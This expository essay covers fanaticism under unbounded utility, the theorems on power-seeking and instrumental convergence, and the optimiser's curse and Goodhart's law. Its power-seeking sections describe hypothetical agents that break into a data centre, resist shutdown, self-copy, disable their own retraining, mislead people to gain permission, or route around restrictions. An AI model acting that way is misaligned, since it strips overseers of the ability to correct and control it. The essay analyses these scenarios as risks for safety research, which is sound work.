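Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes ("fanaticism" is another common name for recklessness). Russell assumes that only the number of happy lives matters. In one arrangement, Earth and the distant planet each play a St. Petersburg game for lives, both decided by tosses of the same dime. If the dime first lands heads on toss n, each place gets 2ⁿ lives. In a second arrangement, a penny is also tossed to choose which place gets a single life, and the other gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1.

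For each place, the second arrangement gives a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. Each number is one less than its counterpart in the first arrangement (2, 4, 8, and so on), so the first is better for both Earth and the planet. By separability, it is better overall. But the total in the second arrangement is always 1 + (2 × 2ⁿ − 1) = 2 × 2ⁿ, the same as in the first.

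The argument for recklessness needs separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this limited principle is consistent. Russell doubts that there is any reason to believe it that wouldn't also support the general principle, which anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must reject. Kosonen suggests limiting separability to distant events that are statistically independent of the agent's gamble. This also avoids the contradiction and still leads to recklessness. The argument survives, but its main premise is less obvious than it first seemed.

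Any reckless theory also ranks some generalised St. Petersburg gamble above every one of the gamble's possible results. Suppose someone who follows the theory holds two independent tickets for this gamble. After playing one, they would trade the winnings, however large, for the other ticket, even though neither ticket was better than the other before play.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a contradiction from even less. He assumed an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, in the sense that an even chance of the next prize or nothing is better than having the current prize for certain. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of prize 1, a 1/8 chance of prize 2, and so on. Now replace every result with something better:

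| Chance | Original result | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | even chance of nothing or prize 1 |
| 1/4 | prize 1 | even chance of nothing or prize 2 |
| 1/8 | prize 2 | even chance of nothing or prize 3 |
| … | … | … |

The new lottery gives prize 1 with probability 1/4, prize 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. The chance of nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so this is the original lottery. Under the dominance principle, replacing each part of a lottery with something better improves the whole, so the lottery is better than itself. The proof doesn't use a utility function or assume that preferences are complete or transitive.

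A defender of unbounded utility can reply that dominance holds only for lotteries with finitely many parts. This reply is harder to accept if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Christiano's second proof uses a lottery with both kinds of outcome. For example, suppose the utilities are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to expected utility are then 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69 and so on. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair has a negative sum. If we leave the first alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every part is positive. The same lottery can therefore be divided entirely into parts that are worse than nothing, or entirely into parts that are better than nothing. Anyone who keeps utility unbounded in both directions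 has to deny that a lottery made up only of good parts is good, or stop ranking such lotteries.

Infinite payoffs make matters worse. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to any sure thing, so it presumably also prefers the same tiny chance of an infinite payoff. This preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build a wonderful finite society or spend its resources looking for infinite value. If it is reckless, it will probably keep looking forever, even as success seems less and less likely.

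### Expected total welfare

Utilitarians who maximise expected total welfare are risk-neutral about lives, and therefore reckless. In one of Kosonen's examples, Charity A saves one life for certain and Charity Z has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. Charity Z saves ten lives in expectation, so these utilitarians let one person die to support it.

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to space settlement in 2003. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On Bostrom's most conservative figures, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ does more good than saving 100,000 lives. Russell points out that sacrificing those lives for such a small reduction in risk would almost certainly achieve nothing.

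Beckstead and Thomas think the practical damage may be limited, because helping civilisation survive and flourish could be the best policy for both finite and infinite payoffs. The reasons for this policy would still be odd. The main reason to prevent climate change might be that people in the distant future could then find a way to produce infinite value, and the harm to the next few generations might be only a minor consideration.

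Russell's results also weaken the theoretical case for maximising expected total welfare. Much of the rule's appeal is that it follows from simple principles such as separability, and it satisfies those principles when there are finitely many possible outcomes. But if there is no limit to how many people might exist, some gambles have no well-defined expected total, and no extension of the rule keeps all of the principles. A utilitarian can consistently accept restricted versions of the principles, but rival theories with bounded utility can keep some of them in full. Russell doesn't endorse any of these options, but he thinks the problem is practical because there are already infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like.

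Christian Tarsney has proposed a weaker rule for such cases, under which a choice is irrational only if it violates stochastic dominance. Kosonen explains that this rule is stricter than it looks, because with enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe, an option with a higher expected value often stochastically dominates its rival overall. This happens less readily for tiny chances of vast payoffs, so Tarsney's rule often lets people either accept or refuse them, though in some cases it still requires people to accept them.

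### Agents that consider every computable world

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved that an agent can't calculate expected utilities if it considers every computable environment, as AIXI does, and has a computable, unbounded utility function. In the paper's model, the environment is an unknown function that returns a number for each input. The agent has seen the outputs for finitely many inputs and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits them. A computable function sets a positive minimum for each probability, so the probabilities can't shrink arbitrarily fast. For example, the nth program in a list might have a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ.

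The expected utility of trying a new input is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, its probability multiplied by the utility of the result. De Blanc shows that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms have a size of at least 1, so the sum does not converge. The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce very large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function stays above B(n) forever. The minimum probabilities shrink at a computable rate, so the payoffs are infinitely often large enough to offset them. A bounded utility function always gives a finite sum, so for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if utility is bounded.

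An agent that penalises hypotheses only for the length of their descriptions can't make a mugger's larger threats unbelievable enough to offset their size. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the mugger can increase the number of victims much faster than the agent can reduce the threat's probability.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything they will ever observe. Suppose utility is computably unbounded from above, which means roughly that a program could find observations that guarantee utility beyond any given level. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because after any finite number of observations there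 are still hypotheses that fit them all and lead to enormous payoffs later. Such an agent couldn't even use expected utility to rank paying the mugger above refusing.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose utility depends on something other than its observations, although the agent's expected utility may still fail to converge. De Blanc also mentions utility functions that no program can compute, some of which are unbounded but have finite expectations. The agent could also consider fewer environments. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function. AIXI's utility is already bounded in its usual form, because its rewards have a maximum and it discounts later ones.

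Even when utility is bounded, there may be no best policy. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter gave an example in which an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time step at which it presses. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. With no discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so every plan to press is worse than some later one. An agent that always preferred to wait would never press the button and would get nothing, which is the worst possible result.

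The problem is a jump in the utility function. Plans that wait longer and longer have utilities that approach 1, but their limit, waiting forever, has a utility of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous, which requires that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. Discounting can achieve this. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, the agent does best by pressing at step 4.

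### Three repairs

Bounding the utility function solves the most problems. It gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value, blocks Christiano's contradictions and makes de Blanc's sums converge, while the agent still maximises expected utility. One drawback is that the agent becomes extremely cautious near the upper bound. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, ten billion years of happy life come very close to that bound. The agent then prefers a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails to one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

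A high ceiling reduces this problem but makes the agent favour long shots again. If the best possible outcome is a million times as good as a sure benefit, the agent will give up the benefit for any chance of that outcome above one in a million. Russell also describes giving each region of the universe its own bounded utility and adding these up, which stops a bounded agent's choices from depending on distant galaxies. But each region's utility can then approach its limit, so that no number of happy lives in one galaxy can make up for a large enough loss in another. These drawbacks matter most for a complete theory of what is good and are easier to accept in an AI agent whose bounded utility covers only the resources it controls.

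Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very unlikely cases as impossible, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this view. The simplest version sets a probability threshold and ignores every outcome below it. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could unfold in countless ways, each with a probability far below it. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties.

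Even this version puts enormous weight on tiny differences in probability near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold counts as no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The agent will also still take reckless gambles above the threshold. If it ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 but its utility is unbounded, it will give up any sure benefit for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a good enough outcome.

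Thresholds can also reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent ignores chances below 1% and otherwise maximises expected money. It prefers a 1.5% chance of $1 million to a sure $100. Now suppose it must choose before a coin toss, and tails cancels whichever option it picked. Its chance of the million is then 0.75%, so it ignores the million and picks the $100. If the coin lands heads, it prefers the chance of the million again and would pay to switch. Kosonen lists this kind of exploitation, known as a money pump, among the problems for alternatives to recklessness. She also describes a view on which people ignore only what they know won't happen. That would deal with a mugger Pascal knows is lying, but not with one he only strongly doubts.

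The remaining repair keeps utility unbounded but restricts the gambles the agent considers, either to those with finitely many outcomes or to those in which probabilities fall fast enough for expected utility to converge. This excludes the St. Petersburg game and the lotteries in Christiano's proofs. But the agent's beliefs then have to fit its utility function. If it cares about the number of happy people, it must assign almost no probability to very large populations, regardless of the evidence, or ignore populations above some size. Christiano doubted that finite lists of outcomes were realistic even for ordinary choices. For example, parents deciding how to raise a child influence what the child will do in every situation it might later face.

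Restricting the gambles also does not prevent recklessness. Each of the devil's tickets has two possible outcomes and a finite expected value, so an agent with this restriction still accepts all 50,000 swaps.

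## Whether maximisers of most goals would seek power

An agent with bounded utility won't always give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but it may still take drastic action for a small gain in expected utility. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win a chess match tomorrow. Winning has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. The robot already has a 99% chance of winning, and it could raise this to 99.9% by breaking into a data centre tonight to use its computers. Its expected utility would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, so a maximiser would break in.

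The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made chess robots the standard example of this problem. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that such a robot would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would copy itself onto other machines and take energy, matter and computing time, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. It would also protect its utility function, because a later version with a different goal might stop playing chess. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might benefit from making itself want revenge, even when taking revenge would set back its other goals, if its rivals could see the change and would leave it alone.

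Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He claimed that some things help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, which later writers often group as power. Bostrom also held that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Designers therefore can't rely on a very capable agent to want what people want. In 2014 he concluded that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine.

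### Why a maximiser doesn't stop at 99%

An agent that accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of success would have no reason to break into the data centre. A maximiser, however, pursues even the smallest gain in probability unless something in its calculation outweighs the gain, such as risk. If the break-in carries a 1% chance that the organisers find out and cancel the match, the robot's chance of winning falls to 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989, so it does not break in. A dislike of trespassing worth 0.01 units of utility has the same effect.

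The goal itself can also make seeking power a waste of time. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources on the way would be irrational for this agent. The chess robot has no reason to resist shutdown once its match is over, though a robot that wanted to win as many games as possible would always have one. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could gain power so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks will be small without knowing the agent's desires.

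Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about rationality in general, but a maximiser scores its options with the utility function it has when it chooses. If changing that function would lead to less of what it now values, the change gets a low score and the agent rejects it.

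### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small decision tree illustrates their main idea. A robot first chooses whether to stay on or let its operators switch it off. If it stays on, it chooses to go to the kitchen, the garden or the workshop and remains there forever. The robot maximises its average reward over infinite time, so only the reward of its final state matters.

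Suppose the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders.

| First move | Final states it leaves open | Orders that make it optimal | Best available reward, averaged over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Stay on | 3 | 18 | 3.75 |

The robot should switch off only if "off" has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the possible reward orderings. If staying on left a thousand final states open, switching off would be optimal in one of every 1,001 orderings.

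The proof works by swapping rewards. If an order makes switching off optimal, exchanging the rewards of "off" and the kitchen makes staying on optimal. Each order that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on. The remaining orders, which put the highest reward in the garden or the workshop, also favour staying on. The same argument works for any other set of four rewards, although ties can make both moves optimal. In general, if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many permutations of every reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

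Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from that state (the last column of the table). They apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, in which the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Death leads to a single final state and survival leaves thousands open, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

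The theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Rewards must depend only on the state, and the environment must have the right symmetries. Real agents rarely behave optimally and often have incomplete information. "Most" is also defined by counting every permutation of a reward function equally, although designers don't choose rewards by permuting them at random. The same kind of counting also gives harmless results, such as that most reward functions discourage a robot from standing forever on any particular spot in a room.

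The action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an alternative that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They also caution that their theorems don't show that superintelligent agents will seek power.

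### Tarsney's more general version

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models agents that face a finite tree of choices and chance events, without rewards or repeated states. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, and the agents maximise the expected value of a utility function over outcomes. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney draws this function at random. The draw favours no outcome over any other and rules out no range of utility functions, but it has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

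Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position that offers the larger set. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a living agent could do nothing and produce the same result as if it had died. Extra money or computing power comes closer to the second case if it helps with every goal.

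These results imply that agents will take risks for power. Suppose an agent's current position has an expected utility of 0.8, a more powerful one has 0.9, and a failed attempt to reach it has 0. The agent will accept up to about an 11% chance of failure. If the two positions are instead worth 0.99 and 0.999, it will accept only up to about a 0.9% chance.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither result applies to them directly. Tarsney can extend the analysis to some of these cases by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but he proves that no measure of power can predict, for every pair of positions, which one an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/4 and each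 of the others 1/12.

| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants the position that better protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the position that gives it a better chance of the one good outcome. Predicting which position a random agent will choose therefore requires some knowledge of how its utilities are distributed.

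The prediction that agents would seek power is strongest for those that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such agents have reason to seek it whatever they want, unless the attempt has very serious downsides or their prospects are already very good, as they might be for a risk-averse agent with a reliable income. The prediction is much weaker in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and pursuing power rules out a quiet private life.

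An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way.

### Agents that care how they get there

Gallow's agents can have preferences about their actions as well as the results. For example, a chess robot might prefer winning without a break-in to winning with one, or the reverse. Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and each desire independent of the others. An agent with a single choice between two options is then equally likely to prefer either, so a random agent is no more likely to break into the data centre than to stay at home.

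With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An option with many possible results averages many random utilities, so its score is usually near the middle, while an option with a certain result can score very high or very low and is therefore more often the best. Gallow doubts that this favours self-improvement, since an agent can't easily predict what it will do once it is more intelligent.

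Gallow finds two more biases when choices come in sequence, one of which is towards keeping current desires. Suppose an agent can later choose between a and b if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose a if it changes them. Keeping them gives it the better of two random utilities, while changing them gives it only one. If all three utilities come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

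The other bias is towards options that lead to more choices, which matches the result from the robot tree. But more choices don't always mean a better chance of survival. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans start with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

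Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is mostly false as Bostrom stated it and gives at best weak support to his prediction of catastrophe. His results differ from Tarsney's partly because Tarsney treats doing nothing while alive as equivalent to being dead. An agent that cares about its own history may value the two differently, so staying alive no longer gives it every outcome that death would. Gallow's model allows for more kinds of desire, but it also treats an agent as equally likely to enjoy or dislike trespassing for its own sake. If training rewards mostly results, the agent may care very little about how it achieves them, and Tarsney's model may be the better guide. Tarsney also points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

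### From seeking power to catastrophe

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims: that power might be useful for most goals, that agents might therefore pursue it, and that they might pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Only the last would be a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

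He objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had designed them. In his example, someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the correct moral values among these options would rank something above helping her, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to hurt her.

The count also depends on how the designer describes shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep. If we replace "off" in the robot tree with five such states, Dreamland contains the best of the eight final states in five-eighths of the orders, so most reward functions now favour entering it. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would probably see all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to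 what agents want. If the agent would prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

Thorstad also examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources between regions of the universe. If the state of one region can affect the agent's utility by at most c, and the agent could gain more than c elsewhere by using that region's resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. An agent that cares about people only a little could therefore ruin them. Thorstad replies that the agent's designers set the value of c for the region where people live, and would presumably make it large.

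Thorstad is right that none of these theorems establishes the prediction of catastrophe. They describe agents whose goals are unknown or arbitrary, and how closely real AI systems resemble such agents depends on how people train them. But he doesn't show that training will succeed, and he leaves open whether less formal arguments could support the prediction.

### Safe utility functions

A utility function can depend on the agent's whole history and on whether the agent had permission, just as it can penalise lying, and it need not depend on resources at all. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. A more useful example is a trading program whose utility depends on what a ruthless profit-maximiser would do in its place. The program scores 1 for making the same trade if that trade is legal, but if the ruthless trader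 would break the law, it scores 1 only for making no trade. This program maximises expected utility and makes good money without ever choosing an illegal trade.

An agent can also have a narrow range of options. Chess programs that far surpass any human player search hard for the best move, but they compare only legal moves, and hacking the opponent's computer is not one of them. Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't by itself lead an agent to take over anything.

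Safe utility functions exist, but that doesn't make them likely. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Designers do know something and can aim for the aversion, but they have to specify it correctly. Suppose an agent loses one unit of utility for every unauthorised action it ever takes, and it learns that its engineers are about to retrain it into a careless version that will take ten. Disabling the retraining is itself unauthorised, but the agent does it because it would lose one unit instead of ten. Scoring each action separately, as the trading program does, avoids this problem, but the designers then need a reliable account of which trades are legal and what the ruthless trader would do. A rule that requires permission has a similar weakness, because an agent might get permission by misleading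 the person who gives it.

Omohundro expected agents to find ways around such restrictions. He argued that an agent given a revulsion to changing its own code might build other agents to do the modified computations. This problem arises when an agent still wants the result and sees the restriction as an obstacle, whereas an agent that also cares about the restriction's purpose has no reason to look for a way around it.

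Training must also instil the safe utility function in the agent. A trading firm can measure profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. If the firm penalises only the violations it detects, it may teach the agent to hide them. One option is to train an unrestricted agent first, then train a second agent to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This might cost about twice as much as training one agent, and the unrestricted agent could do harm before the second is ready.

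Thorstad suggests that an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore every action whose probability is below some threshold. The agent would still choose the highest-scoring action that passed, so it could choose a catastrophic one that passed only because the estimate was wrong.

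## How choosing the highest score selects for error

An agent that compares many actions will probably choose one that it has overestimated. Suppose it has 100 options that are all worth exactly 0, and its estimate of each contains a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 on average, and gets 0.

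Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that if people take uncertain estimates at face value and pick the highest, they should expect to be disappointed even when every estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment is 0.85 with three options, about 2 with 30 and nearly 5 with a million. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1:

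| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of a mistake in a simulation.

If the options are all equally good, the curse makes the agent expect too much but can't lead it to a worse option. It can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, they ranged from 36 to 60. An agent that trusts them opens the box labelled 60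 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with basketball:

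- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- Extremal: very high values of the measure occur in unusual conditions, where its relationship to the goal is different. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
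- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial: other people with different goals manipulate the measure. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The optimiser's curse is an example of the regressional kind. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best choice, even though that score is too high. A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that it isn't Goodhart's law. But the boxes of coins show that the highest score can be a bad choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Even when all the errors come from the same distribution, whether Garrabrant's claim holds depends on the shape of that distribution.

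### Normal errors

Garrabrant's claim holds if both the values and the errors are normal. Let each option have a true value V with mean 0 and variance σ², and a score S = V + N, where the noise N is independent of V and has mean 0 and variance τ². If an option scores s, a true value of v requires noise of s − v. The probability density of v is therefore proportional to

exp(−v²/2σ²) × exp(−(s − v)²/2τ²)

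As a function of v, this is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. The derivative of the exponent is zero there, which gives v/σ² = (s − v)/τ². Solving for v gives

E[V | S = s] = s × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score. If values and errors vary equally, the fraction is one half. The table shows the average result of picking the highest score when both have a standard deviation of 1:

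| Options compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

As the agent compares more options, the gap between the winner's score and its true value grows, but the true value rises too. Noisier scores make the search less useful but not harmful. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winner's true value falls to a tenth of its score, so the winner of 100 options scores 7.93 but is worth 0.79.

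### Errors with heavier tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of further selection depends on how common very large errors are (the tail of the error distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and value among the highest-scoring options falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

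This example is similar to some of theirs. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors come from one of three distributions. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors average 1. The power-law errors are always at least 1, with a probability density proportional to 1/x⁴. The table shows the expected true value of an option with a given score.

| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
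|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The columns differ because the two error distributions treat large errors differently. An option worth 1 needs an error of 1 to score 2, while an option worth 0 needs an error of 2. To score 100, they need errors of 99 and 100. With normal errors, the better option is 4.5 times as likely as the other to score 2 and about 13,000 times as likely to score 10, so a higher score is stronger evidence that an option is the better one. With exponential errors, the better option is 2.7 times as likely to get any of these scores, so a higher score adds no information about which option is better.

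With power-law errors, the better option is 16 times as likely to score 2 but only 1.04 times as likely to score 100. A score of 100 almost certainly comes from an enormous error, which could have happened to any option. An agent that searches until it finds such a score therefore does no better than one that picks at random, although it could have got 0.71 by choosing an option that scored 2.

The tail of the true values matters too. If values and errors both follow power laws and the values have the heavier tail, the highest-scoring options are outstanding ones, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and true value among them approaches 1. If the errors have the heavier tail, the correlation eventually becomes negative as selection gets stricter, but this may require very strict selection. In one of their examples, it happens only among about the top one in four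 million options.

They also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can be. Let ρ be the correlation between score and value across all options. With heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. When values and errors are both normally distributed, they give a rough point after which score and value are only weakly correlated among the selected options, although further selection still helps.

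| Correlation across all options | Limit with heavy-tailed errors | Correlation becomes weak with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% | top 12% |
| 0.99 | top 14% | top 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | top 1% | beyond the top 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

A measure with a correlation of 0.99 would pass most tests, yet if its errors are heavy-tailed, it might not be safe for picking out the best tenth of options. The rule is rough, and in the example with a threshold of one in four million, harm begins only under much stronger selection. But designers usually calculate the correlation from ordinary options, which reveal little about the tail.

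El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure of satisfaction accurately reflects the user's underlying taste but underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between measured and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction (61,099) had an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the highest actual satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling.

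### Errors that depend on the value

These theorems assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the option's true value, which is often unrealistic. For example, companies with small real profits have the most reason to invent large ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tails are heaviest for the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit.

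Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in two settings. In the first, values and errors are both normal and have a covariance of c, which is positive if better options tend to have higher errors. With heavy selection, the expected value of the selected options is then approximately the minimum score required, multiplied by

(σ² + c)/(σ² + τ² + 2c)

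If σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, this fraction is 0.8 with no dependence, 0.71 with c = 0.25 and 1 with c = −0.25. Negative dependence helps here because an option has to be very good to score highly despite its error. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, meaning that the correlation among the top options goes to zero but their value keeps rising.

The result depends on the assumption that values vary more than errors. Suppose values have variance 1, errors have variance τ² = 4, and the covariance between them is c = −1.5. The expected change in value per unit of score is then (1 + c)/(1 + τ² + 2c) = −0.25, so higher scores mean lower values on average, even though values and errors are jointly normal.

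In their second setting, true values can't fall below 0 and average 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst options. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the selected options falls towards 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter, because only options with extremely low values are then likely to have errors large enough to reach the required score. If the density of errors of size x falls in proportion to 1/x³, doubling the required score cuts the expected value to a quarter. If it falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, doubling the score cuts the expected value to an eighth. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this example to show that dependence between errors and true values matters, and they call for research on how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

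### Is maximisation at fault?

Choosing the option with the highest score does not always maximise expected utility. An agent that knows how noisy its scores are should expect a high-scoring option to be worth less than its score. Smith and Winkler propose that the agent start with a prior, a probability distribution over the options' true values before it sees any scores. It then updates the prior with the scores using Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest posterior expectation, the expected value given all the scores. They call this "disciplined skepticism".

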